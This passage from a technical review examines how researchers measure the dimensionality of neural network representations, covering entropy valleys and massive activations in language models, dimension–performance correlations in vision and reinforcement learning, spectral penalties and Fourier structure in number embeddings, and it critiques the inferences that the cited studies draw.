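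They connect the fall to a loss of variety in the model's solutions. On problems from a mathematics competition, the final model did better than the version from before reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. A model that keeps producing similar solutions would behave this way. The connection to the spectrum is indirect, because the spectrum was computed from last-token vectors for web text, not from solutions to maths problems. The three training stages also differ in both data and objectives, so a single sequence of models cannot show which of these changed the effective rank.

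### Before and after a nonlinearity

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately after attention has moved information between tokens. It expands the token's vector into a larger number of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each unit, and projects the result back to the original size. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) measured the spectrum of these hidden units just before and after the nonlinear function, throughout the training of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Every token in a batch was treated as a row of the data matrix.

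The participation ratio and the spectral entropy were generally higher after the nonlinearity than before it. Jha and Reagen describe this as the nonlinearity returning variance to inactive directions and adding new degrees of freedom.

The second part of this description is true only of linear dimensions. Suppose a single number x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, drives two units with activations x and −x. All the variance lies along one direction, so the participation ratio is 1. After a ReLU, the activations are max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), the covariance eigenvalues are 1/6 and 1/24, and the participation ratio rises to 1.47. The intrinsic dimension remains 1 because x still determines both activations. The ReLU has bent a line into an L shape, which can be useful because a later linear layer can now compute |x| by adding the two activations, which it could not do before. But this example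 involves no learning, so a rise in the participation ratio does not by itself show that a network has learned anything.

The size of the rise in participation ratio is more informative, because it varied with the network's design. Most transformers normalise each token's vector before passing it to a sub-layer. When Jha and Reagen removed this normalisation from GPT-2 models, the ratio in the first two layers rose 20- to 300-fold with ReLU as the activation function. With GELU, a smoother function, the ratio hardly changed in the early layers. Without normalisation, the GELU model also predicted worse, with a perplexity of 3.22 against 2.99 for ReLU, although GELU had been slightly better with normalisation.

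The spectra also depended on the optimiser, the rule that uses errors to update the weights. With the common optimiser AdamW, the spectra before the nonlinearity collapsed onto a few directions in early layers, and the nonlinearity then greatly raised the participation ratio. With the newer Muon, the spectra were already fairly flat, the rise was small and predictions were better. Jha and Reagen call the nonlinearity's effect "repair" under AdamW and "refinement" under Muon. These labels assume that the network needs the flatter spectrum. The comparison cannot test that assumption, because changing the optimiser changes every weight.

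### Entropy and intrinsic dimension across depth

The best-known pattern across layers is in what Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) call prompt entropy. In *Layer by Layer*, they computed it at each layer as the spectral entropy of an uncentred matrix whose rows are the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt. In Pythia-410M on Wikipedia text, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The fall deepened during training and was larger in larger Pythia models. In BERT, which sees the text on both sides of every token, prompt entropy stayed high across layers. Mamba, which is not a transformer, had a flatter curve.

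*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, covers two more recent models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has the same high–low–high curve. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy is high at the first layer, drops sharply, and then climbs to a peak around layer 27. "Mid-layer" is a loose description, since in some models entropy starts falling almost immediately.

Intrinsic dimension appears to show the opposite. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied five pretrained models on three datasets and found a phase of high intrinsic dimension partway through the layers. Representations in this phase were the first to transfer well to other tasks, and they could predict the representations of other models. Models in which the phase started earlier tended to be better at language modelling. Cheng and colleagues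 interpret the phase as the point where a model first forms a full linguistic abstraction of its input. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) pursues the idea with brain scans. It uses an estimator related to TwoNN that can use more distant neighbours, where noise matters less, and it chooses the scale separately for each model and checkpoint.

One very long vector can give a middle layer low entropy while leaving its estimated intrinsic dimension high. Suppose 99 tokens form a cloud for which TwoNN gives a dimension of 10. The logarithms in its formula then sum to 99/10, or 9.9. Adding a token extremely far from all the others leaves their nearest neighbours unchanged. The new token's own two nearest neighbours are at almost the same distance from it, so it adds almost nothing to the sum, and the estimate becomes 100/9.9, or about 10.1. But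 the new token can contribute nearly all the squared length in the matrix, which makes the effective rank close to 1.

### The mid-layer fall as a bottleneck

Skean and colleagues interpreted the fall in entropy as an information bottleneck, in which the middle layers discard irrelevant detail and keep what matters. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already suggested this for Llama3-8B and reported a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and test scores in that model.

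Some evidence supported this view. On 32 tasks that use a model's vectors to classify, cluster or rank texts, vectors from intermediate layers usually beat those from the last layer, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. A model trained to predict image patches in sequence had a similar valley, with its best accuracy at the same depth. Prompts with more repeated tokens had lower entropy in the middle layers, which is expected if the model discards redundancy. But repeated tokens tend to have similar vectors in any model that represents similar inputs similarly, so this last result fits almost any account.

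Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at each step inside a layer. The large drop appeared after the residual connections, where a sub-layer adds its output to the residual stream. Compression was only mild in the normalised input to attention and in the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network before they were added to the stream. The researchers concluded that residual connections filter out noise.

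### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the fall in entropy to the first token of the prompt, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text. They tested six models, including Pythia 410M, LLaMA3 8B and Gemma 7B, on 7,500 maths problems. In the early layers, the first token acquired a massive activation that made its vector a thousand to ten thousand times longer, and entropy fell at the same point. In Gemma 7B, a similar imbalance arose because the other tokens' vectors shrank. Across models, the correlation between layer-to-layer changes in the first token's vector length and in entropy averaged −0.9. In Pythia 410M, the jump in length came at layer 5 regardless of the input.

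The same layers developed attention sinks. An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read, and in a sink most of that weight goes to one uninformative token, which here is the first token.

The fall in entropy follows from the length of the vector by simple algebra. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, s₁², is the most squared length that any single direction can capture. It must be at least what the first token's own direction captures:

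s₁² ≥ M + Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ = M + aR,

where the sum runs over the other tokens, θᵢ is the angle between token i and the first token, and a, between 0 and 1, measures how well the others line up with it. The total squared length is M + R. Writing c for M/R, the leading direction's share is therefore at least

p = (c + a) / (c + 1).

For a given leading share, entropy is highest when the remainder is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the rank. As long as p is at least 1/r, this gives

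H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1).

Suppose the first token's squared length is 99 times the sum of the others' squared lengths, and the rank is 100. Even if every other token is orthogonal to it, p is 0.99. The three terms are then about 0.010, 0.046 and 0.046, so the entropy is at most about 0.102 and the effective rank is at most about e^0.102, or 1.11. The participation ratio is about 1.02.

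### Deleting the massive activation

The theorem shows that such a vector must lower the entropy, but not that it causes the whole drop in real models. To test this, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the vector from forming in LLaMA3 8B by deleting only the first layer's feed-forward output for the first token. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and entropy remained at about 0.5 bits in later layers instead of dropping to 0.02. The sinks also disappeared. Normally 85–100% of heads gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.3, but after the deletion none did.

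The size of the effect depends on whether the entropy is in bits or normalised. The paper's text gives these values in bits, but its figures label the entropy as normalised. If 0.5 is in bits, it corresponds to an effective rank of only 1.4. If it is a fraction of the maximum, it corresponds to an effective rank of 10 for a 100-token prompt. The normal value of 0.02 means an effective rank of 1.1 or less in either unit, so the deletion clearly removed a large part of the compression, but some may remain.

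Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop the massive activation in several stages. Deleting one stage restored part of the entropy, and deleting all of them eliminated the drop in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention exceptions in which sinks persisted even though the entropy had recovered, so the two effects do not always occur together.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the start of massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. At layer 7, its values are concentrated in units to which the normalisation step gives large learned weights. The feed-forward network then amplifies the result several hundredfold, and the residual stream carries it to later layers. Shi and colleagues report a single layer of origin in every model family they examined, which is hard to reconcile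 with the several stages in Pythia and Qwen2. The two groups may be using different thresholds for when massive activations begin.

They also found that the vector, once formed, is nearly the same for every input and changes little from layer to layer. Qwen3-4B has no beginning-of-text marker, so its first token is an ordinary word that differs between prompts. The layers before the jump must therefore remove most of the differences between first words.

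### What the fall shows about the other tokens

The bottleneck interpretation concerns the whole prompt, but one token almost entirely determines the measured entropy. In the example with a rank of 100, suppose the other 99 token vectors have equal lengths and are perpendicular to the first and to one another. Those 99 vectors alone have an effective rank of 99, but the whole matrix has an effective rank of 1.11. If they instead lie along one line perpendicular to the first, their own effective rank is 1 and that of the whole matrix is 1.06. Completely compressing the rest of the prompt therefore lowers the effective rank of the whole matrix by only 0.05.

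In general, if the other tokens are perpendicular to the first, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) × H(others),

so with p = 0.99 the entropy of the other tokens counts for 1% of its value. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that their upper bound almost coincides with the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. This confirms that the first token dominates. It doesn't confirm anything about the others, because when p is close to 1 every arrangement of them gives nearly the same value.

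The first token's contribution can be removed by dropping it from the matrix and recomputing the entropy, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report this value. Centring would not help, because in a prompt of 100 tokens, subtracting the mean leaves 99% of the first token's squared length in place. The deletion in LLaMA3 8B is an imperfect substitute because it changes the network. Without the sinks, attention has to go to other tokens, which may alter their vectors too.

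The compression may also affect the analyst's measurements more than the network's computation. Attention and the feed-forward network take only the normalised vectors as input, and these all have similar lengths. If the 100 perpendicular tokens in the example all had the same length, their effective rank would be 100. Normalisation probably explains why Skean and colleagues found a large drop in the residual stream but only a mild one at the input to attention. They attributed the difference to residual connections filtering noise, but a long vector that normalisation shortens would produce the same difference.

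The fall in entropy is therefore not evidence that middle layers discard detail, though they may still do so. Studies that use only the last token of each passage, as Li and colleagues did, avoid this problem, so the phases of pretraining need a different explanation.

### Does the three-stage account follow?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that transformers generally process text in three stages, which they call Mix–Compress–Refine. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85%, the massive activation compresses the representation and the attention sinks stop most of the mixing. In the last 15%, the vectors become more similar in length and attention focuses on specific positions to prepare the prediction.

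The deletion experiment supports part of the second stage. In LLaMA3 8B, the massive activation causes the sinks, and a head that gives most of its weight to the first token has little left for mixing the others. It's reasonable to conclude that the massive activation limits mixing in this model.

The claim about compression has weaker support. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues write that a few dominant directions in the middle layers preserve high-level context and discard redundancy. But the most dominant direction is that of the first token's vector, which Shi and colleagues found to be nearly identical for every input. A vector that does not depend on the prompt cannot carry the prompt's context. Any compressed summary must be in the other tokens, which the entropy barely measures.

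The boundaries between the stages are also less regular than the percentages suggest. In LLaMA3 8B the massive activation forms in the first layer, which leaves almost no room for a mixing stage. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues read answers to multiple-choice questions out of intermediate layers, the larger models' accuracy stayed flat until about 40–60% of the way through and then rose sharply, in the middle of the second stage. They acknowledge the lag but don't add a stage, because the massive activation neither appears nor disappears there.

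They argue that compression helps question answering and classification but hinders next-token prediction. Their evidence is that changes in performance line up with changes in compression across layers. Linear probes on several question-answering and classification datasets did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, while next-token prediction improved up to the last layer. However, the final layers have to predict a specific next token, and this alone could make their vectors worse for classifying a whole text, whether or not earlier layers compress.

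Shi and colleagues provide some evidence on how the massive activation affects performance. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they zeroed a fraction of the first token's values at the input to attention, starting with the units that had the largest normalisation weights. They did this in every layer after the massive activation forms. Zeroing 10–70% of the values raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.4 to between 64.6 and 64.9. Zeroing all of them lowered the average to 37.9, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 53.8 to 27.7, close to guessing. When they fine-tuned the model with all the values zeroed, the average recovered to 62.2. In a model fine-tuned on maths, zeroing all the values reduced performance much less, and the score on one set of word problems rose slightly.

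So the model relies on having something to attend to at the first position, though training can largely replace it. This is evidence about the sinks, not the low entropy. The mask appears to change what attention reads but leave the long vector in the residual stream. If so, the entropy would have stayed low both when performance collapsed and when it improved.

A more direct test of the three-stage account would be to repeat the probing experiments in LLaMA3 8B after deleting the massive activation. If probes on the middle layers still classified texts best, compression by the first token could not be the reason. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report no task scores for the altered model.

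## Whether dimension predicts or causes performance

A researcher can also ask whether a network's spectrum predicts how well it performs. If it does, a dimension count would be useful even when nobody understands the network's computation. Many studies report that dimension correlates with performance, but some link good performance to high dimension and others to low dimension.

### Choosing a vision model without labels

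In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled data, for example by giving similar vectors to two crops of the same photograph. Such training can fail through dimensional collapse, in which the vectors vary along only a few directions. In *RankMe* (2022), Garrido and colleagues proposed measuring this collapse by effective rank, which is computed from singular values. They concluded that effective rank on the training images predicts accuracy on other datasets, so a developer could use it to compare models without labels.

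Garrido and colleagues measured the output of the projector, a small network that is attached to the main one during training and is missing from most published models. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, used the main network's last layer instead. They tested 260 vision models on six image datasets, fitting a linear classifier to each model's representations. The rank correlation between effective rank and the classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. Intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, predicted accuracy more consistently, and models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. The correlations ranged from −0.18 for scenes to −0.76 for flower species. Intrinsic dimension remained a significant predictor on five of the six datasets after they controlled for the number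 of parameters.

These two results are compatible, since the ring with a participation ratio of 4 also had an intrinsic dimension of only 1.

Effective rank correlated much more strongly with accuracy when Arputharaj and colleagues compared models within one class of architecture. The correlation was significant in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset, and reached 0.94. Width could explain this, because a wider layer can have a higher effective rank, and the wider models in a family are often larger and more accurate. For one family, RegNet, dividing effective rank by width changed the correlation on CIFAR-100 images from 0.90 to −0.54.

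Dividing effective rank by layer width does not fully control for width. In simulated spectra with a fixed positive power-law exponent, effective rank grew more slowly than width, so the ratio fell as layers widened. If wider models are more accurate, the ratio will correlate negatively with accuracy even if the shape of the spectrum has no effect on it. Comparing models of equal width would be more informative.

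The choice of classifier can also produce a correlation. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted a classifier by least squares, whose numerical stability depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. That ratio had a correlation of 0.55 with accuracy on satellite images. Most of the ratio's significant correlations disappeared when they classified each image by its nearest neighbour instead.

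They also tested the idea that representations are best when the power-law exponent is close to 1. If that were true, accuracy would rise with the exponent among models with exponents below 1, but it fell on three datasets, including ImageNet.

### Studies that favour high dimension

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that vision networks whose representations of natural images filled more dimensions were better at predicting how monkey and human visual cortex responded to new images. These networks were also better at learning new categories. Simple overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the predictions were tested on new images. But researchers usually make such predictions by fitting a regression from the network's activity to the brain's, and a representation with many strong directions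 gives the regression more usable predictors, whether or not the network processes images as the cortex does.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR 2026) also reports that higher dimension predicts better performance on data unlike the training data, across several architectures, optimisers and datasets. It measures the dimension of each familiar class's object manifold, the cloud of representations that a network gives to images of that class. For models pretrained on ImageNet, the geometry of these manifolds predicted performance on unfamiliar data more reliably than accuracy on familiar data did. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* likewise links higher dimension to better performance on image classes that were absent from training.

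A plausible reason is that a network that only has to separate dogs from cats can give every dog nearly the same vector and still do its task, but a later classifier could not use those vectors to tell breeds apart. This result doesn't contradict the finding about intrinsic dimension, because Arputharaj and colleagues measured it across all the images in the dataset on which they tested each model, not the spread within each familiar class.

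*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) analysed 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, with 1.2 to 306 million parameters. Yadav computed the participation ratio of the last layer before the classifier, using 2,000 images. The ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.64 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.50 for ImageNet images.

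To control for size, Yadav predicted both the participation ratio and accuracy from the logarithm of the parameter count, then correlated the residuals. This partial correlation was 0.75 for CIFAR-10 and 0.67 for ImageNet. Size therefore does not explain the relationship, but architecture, training recipe or layer width still might. The 52 models are also not independent, because models in the same family share much of their design, so the reported p-value, below 10⁻¹⁰, is too small. Arputharaj and colleagues handled this dependence by resampling whole groups of related models.

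### Why the direction changes

Yadav found the opposite relationship in language models. Among eight encoders fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, those with lower participation ratios tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.96).

| Source | Networks | Measure | Better performance goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arputharaj and colleagues | 260 vision models | Effective rank | Higher values, mainly within an architecture |
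| Arputharaj and colleagues | 260 vision models | Intrinsic dimension | Lower values |
| Elmoznino and Bonner | Vision models compared with visual cortex | Dimension of image representations | Higher values |
| *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* | Image classifiers | Dimension within each class | Higher values, for unfamiliar data |
| Yadav | 52 ImageNet classifiers | Participation ratio | Higher values |
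| Yadav | 8 fine-tuned language encoders | Participation ratio | Lower values |

The number of classes may explain part of the reversal. Suppose a classifier maps every member of a class to the same point, and the points for K equally common classes are all the same distance apart. Two such points lie on a line, three form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. In general, the points have equal variance along K − 1 directions and none along any other, so the participation ratio is K − 1.

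For two classes the ideal participation ratio is 1, and the most accurate encoder had 1.27 while the least accurate had 4.43. On a task with three classes, where the ideal is 2, the most accurate of four models had 1.89 and the least accurate 5.21. For ImageNet's thousand classes the ideal is 999, so a better classifier has much more room to spread out its representations. This explanation is a conjecture, and it assumes that classes are equally far apart, which real classes need not be. If it is right, the participation ratio partly measures how closely a network's output matches the label set, and its correlation with accuracy is not surprising.

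Encoders tend to reduce the participation ratio between their first and last layers, while decoder-only models, which generate text, increase it. Yadav suggests that a larger change in either direction means better representations. He measures the change as the logarithm of the last layer's value divided by the first layer's, which he calls "total compression". For 15 decoder-only models, he reports a correlation of 0.69 between total compression and representation quality. However, his measure of quality is the last layer's participation ratio, which is also the numerator in total compression. He did not measure these models' accuracy.

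Two quantities that share a term will usually correlate. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between X − Y and X is 1/√2, or about 0.71. So if the logarithms of the first- and last-layer dimensions were uncorrelated and had equal variance, they would produce about the correlation that Yadav reports.

### Adding noise and removing components

Yadav also claims "bidirectional causality" between dimension and accuracy, based on two experiments with networks trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. In the first, he added random noise to the last hidden layer during testing. The participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes across three networks and seven noise levels.

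| Network | Participation ratio, before and after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9.8 to 229 | −1.5 points |
| ResNet34 | 9.2 to 226 | −1.7 points |
| DenseNet121 | 10.0 to 676 | −75.7 points |

In the noise experiment, higher dimension went with lower accuracy, the reverse of the pattern among the 52 classifiers, where a higher participation ratio went with higher accuracy. If the experiment showed that dimension affects accuracy, the correlation among those classifiers would be misleading. Dimension is also hard to accept as the cause because ResNet18 lost only 1.5 points of accuracy when its dimension increased 23-fold. DenseNet121 had by far the largest changes in both dimension and accuracy, so it probably accounts for much of the pooled correlation.

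Noise corrupts the information that the classifier reads as well as raising the participation ratio, and simple algebra separates these effects. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions, the classifier reads nine of them, each with variance 4, and the other 503 have no variance. The participation ratio is 9. Now add independent noise with variance 0.36 in one of three ways:

- In all 512 dimensions, the participation ratio rises to (36 + 512 × 0.36)² / (9 × 4.36² + 503 × 0.36²), or about 205, and the classifier's input becomes slightly noisier.
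- In the 503 unused dimensions only, it rises to about 225, and the classifier's output does not change at all.
- In the nine dimensions that the classifier reads, it stays at exactly 9, and the classifier's input is as noisy as in the first case.

In this example, all the damage comes from noise that would not change the participation ratio on its own. Yadav obtained similar correlations with four kinds of noise and takes this as evidence that the relationship is causal. But each kind both corrupts the signal and spreads variance over many directions, so testing more kinds of noise cannot separate the two effects.

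In the second experiment, Yadav kept only the leading principal components of the same layer. ResNet18 started with 512 dimensions and an accuracy of 86.84%. Keeping 16 components lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, keeping nine lowered it by 0.05, and keeping eight lowered it by 3.02. Yadav calls the reduction in dimension an improvement in geometry and treats the stable accuracy as the other half of the causal claim.

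Removing components did not raise accuracy, as it should have if lower dimension caused higher accuracy. The experiment does show that this classifier needs little outside its nine leading components. Accuracy falls sharply at eight because ten equally spaced class centres need exactly nine dimensions. Removing the ninth component moves some of the centres closer together, and the network begins to confuse those classes. The damage depends on what information the deleted direction carried, not on the participation ratio, which fell only from 8.1 to 7.4 at that step.

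### Rank collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers a better test because, after some researchers proposed a link between rank and performance, others varied many possible causes. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the total future reward of each action. Its training target is the reward it just received plus its own estimate of future reward, a procedure called bootstrapping.

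Kumar and colleagues, in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found that the effective rank of the network's features collapses during training with bootstrapping, and that errors in fitting the correct values rise as the rank falls. Effective rank is the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum. The rank did not collapse when the network learned without bootstrapping, from the rewards that had followed each action.

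The rank of the last hidden layer is plausibly linked to performance, because it limits how many coordinates the output layer can combine. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested how far this link extends in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, using agents that learned from fixed recordings of earlier play, mostly of Atari games.

Among agents trained with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, those with higher effective rank scored better. When Gulcehre and colleagues included more models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with low rank scored as well as the best in the narrow comparison, and others with high rank scored poorly.

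Dead units explain part of the correlation between rank and performance. A ReLU unit is dead if its output is zero for every input, so it adds nothing to the rank. A layer with D units, of which η are dead, has a rank of at most D − η. High learning rates produce more dead units, which can both lower the rank and harm performance. In a comparison of 256 configurations on two games, rank and score were strongly correlated in ReLU networks but not in networks that used tanh, a smooth function that does not produce dead units in this way.

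Gulcehre and colleagues also found ways to change the rank without the expected change in performance. A strong additional training objective prevented rank collapse, but the agents scored worse. In another experiment, they copied a partly trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's play. With Q-learning, the copy's rank levelled off while its performance collapsed. When the copy learned from the actual returns, its rank rose but its performance still fell. Agents that imitated the recorded actions had higher ranks than Q-learning agents but lower scores. The imitators' rank also collapsed at high learning rates, so bootstrapping cannot be the only cause of rank collapse.

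Gulcehre and colleagues also calculated an "average treatment effect" of high rank, which was large for ReLU agents on one game. They compared agents whose rank happened to be above a threshold with those below it, so dead units and other hidden differences can still distort the estimate, as they acknowledge.

Even for choosing a learning rate, rank was useful only at some stages of training. After 2 million training steps, picking the agent with the highest rank gave an average regret (shortfall from the best choice) of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for picking the one with the fewest dead units. After 20 million steps, the regret was 0.40 using rank and 0.25 using dead units. Very severe collapse tended to accompany poor performance, as the limit on coordinates would suggest. Above that level, rank was little help in predicting performance unless the other settings were held constant.

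### Training towards a chosen spectrum

Researchers can add a penalty to the training objective that pushes a network's spectrum towards a chosen shape. If networks trained with and without the penalty share the same design, data and settings, and otherwise differ only in random initialisation, a consistent difference in performance must result from the penalty. Correlations across published models cannot establish causation, because those models differ in many ways at once.

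Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, applied this method to the 1/n spectrum that Stringer's group had reported in mouse visual cortex. According to the theory, a smooth code needs an exponent above 1 + 2/d, where d is the dimension of the set of inputs. Nassar and colleagues assumed that d is large and aimed for an exponent of 1. For each eigenvalue λₙ from the tenth onwards, they set a target γₙ proportional to 1/n and added

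(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)

to the training objective, averaged over the layer and multiplied by a chosen strength. The second term adds a further penalty when an eigenvalue is above its target.

The networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits, then tested on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to cause mistakes. With one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalised network was much more robust than the ordinary one, although it had seen no attacked images during training. Its spectrum was also flatter, so it used more dimensions. These results come from three random seeds, using the best of three penalty strengths.

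In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, penalising the spectrum of only the last layer did not improve robustness, but penalising all three did. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, penalising the last layer was enough. Nassar and colleagues also trained networks in which they instead penalised how sensitive the prediction error was to each pixel. These networks resisted attacks better than the spectrally penalised ones, although their spectra did not follow 1/n. A 1/n spectrum is therefore not necessary for robustness, and having one only in the last hidden layer is not always sufficient.

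An experiment with a single target exponent also cannot show that the target is better than others. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, therefore trained networks towards many exponents. For fully connected networks on handwritten digits, both accuracy and robustness were best at exponents of about 2 to 3, which correspond to fewer dimensions than a 1/n spectrum. For a convolutional network on natural images, the best exponent depended on the measure, with accuracy highest below 1 and robustness highest at around 3.

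Accuracy varied little. In the network with one hidden layer, it stayed between 93% and 95%, and a strong penalty never raised it above the unpenalised network's. Robustness varied more, but it did not change under a weak penalty aimed at the exponent the network would have reached anyway. This suggests that the weak penalty had little effect apart from moving the spectrum.

Gerum and colleagues also discuss earlier evidence that the best networks trained without a spectral penalty have exponents near 1. They suggest that successful training may lead to this exponent even though forcing a network towards it does not help. Both findings can be true because the first is a correlation across trained networks, while the second comes from deliberately changing the exponent.

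### From a cause to a mechanism

Penalizing the spectrum during training does not isolate its effect on robustness, because training can satisfy the penalty only by changing the weights, and those changes may affect robustness in other ways. By contrast, rescaling the units of a ReLU network can change the spectrum without changing any output, which leaves robustness to attacks on the image unchanged.

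The claim that changing the spectrum improves robustness is therefore incomplete without a description of how the spectrum is changed. Rescaling units has no effect on robustness, while Nassar and colleagues' penalty improves it. The claim would be more convincing if several unrelated ways of producing the same spectrum gave the same gain in robustness. A useful control would be a penalty that changes the weights by a similar amount but leaves the spectrum unchanged.

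If training all layers towards some spectral exponent reliably made networks more robust, that would establish a cause of performance and be useful to engineers. It would still not explain how a network recognises a 7. One robust network might rely on the horizontal stroke at the top, while another might rely on the lower left of the image being empty. Both could have the same spectrum and accuracy, but erasing the stroke would cause many more errors in the first network than in the second.

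A mechanism has to predict such differences, whereas knowing how an exponent affects average robustness only lets us predict how that average changes when someone retrains the network. The learning rate also affects performance, often strongly, but knowing its effect does not reveal the algorithm that a trained network uses.

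## Controlled training: Fourier peaks and variance compared with use

Researchers who control a network's training can also test whether it uses the most prominent structure in its activity. Two sets of experiments did this and found opposite failures. In the first, an obvious pattern in the Fourier spectrum of a language model's vectors for numbers did not guarantee that a linear probe could read the corresponding property. In the second, small networks relied on a feature that accounted for only about 5% of the variance in a layer.

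### Fourier peaks in number embeddings

A language model keeps one vector for each token, its embedding, and looks it up before processing any context. The Llama 3 tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, gives every integer from 0 to 999 a token of its own. We can therefore put the thousand embeddings in numerical order and look for a pattern that repeats every T numbers. Its Fourier coefficient is

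F = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πin/T),

where e(n) is the embedding of the number n, N is 1,000, and the sum runs over all the numbers. The power is the squared length of F, which adds up the contributions of all the units. A Fourier peak is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained language model it examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings. Period 2 corresponds to whether a number is odd or even, and period 10 to its last digit, but the peaks alone do not show that the models have learned these properties.

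To test this, Fu and colleagues trained three models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a transformer. The other two were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update a memory: an LSTM, which is an older design, and Gated DeltaNet, a newer one with a simpler memory update. The transformer and Gated DeltaNet had about 320 million parameters each, and the LSTM had 232 million. Linear probes then had to predict a number's remainder after division by T from its embedding, for numbers left out of the probe's training. The score was Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

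κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

A κ of 0% is chance level and 100% is perfect. For comparison, Fu and colleagues also represented each number only by how often it occurs in the training text.

| Representation of the numbers | Fourier peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | κ, period 2 | κ, period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
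| Frequency in the text | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The transformer's score of 85% corresponds to the probe classifying the last digit correctly for about 87% of the numbers it had not seen. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but a probe on it did no better than chance. The last row involves no model, and its peaks presumably arise because writers favour round numbers.

Large pretrained models do pass the probe test. Fu and colleagues obtained nearly perfect scores for periods 2, 5 and 10 in eight of them. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes that assume a sine-and-cosine code to decode numbers from the activations of six language models, with more than 90% accuracy in most cases. The LSTM is therefore an unusual language model, but one could not have told this from its Fourier peaks.

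### Between-class and within-class scatter

Sorting the numbers into T classes by their remainder when divided by T helps explain how a peak and a probe can disagree. The between-class scatter S_B is the covariance of the class means. The within-class scatter S_W is the average covariance of the embeddings around their class mean. S_B and S_W add up to the ordinary covariance matrix.

The Fourier sum for period T gives the same weight to every number with the same remainder when divided by T, so it depends only on the class means. Fu and colleagues use this to show that the total between-class variance (the sum of the diagonal entries of S_B) equals Φ_T / N, where Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). The Fourier spectrum also gives the total within-class variance, but not the directions in which either kind of variance lies.

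Their theorem shows that power at a period, Φ_T, is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed. If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can predict the remainder better than chance. But for any period, there are embeddings with arbitrarily large Φ_T whose remainders no linear classifier can predict appreciably better than chance.

The first part needs a qualification, because zero power shows only that the two classes have the same average embedding. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six numbers correctly. The first part does hold for logistic regression, the kind of probe Fu and colleagues used, when it is fitted to all the numbers. If the classes have equal averages and equal sizes, the best fit gives the embedding zero weight.

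For the second part, Fu and colleagues write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below n. They then give it a one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

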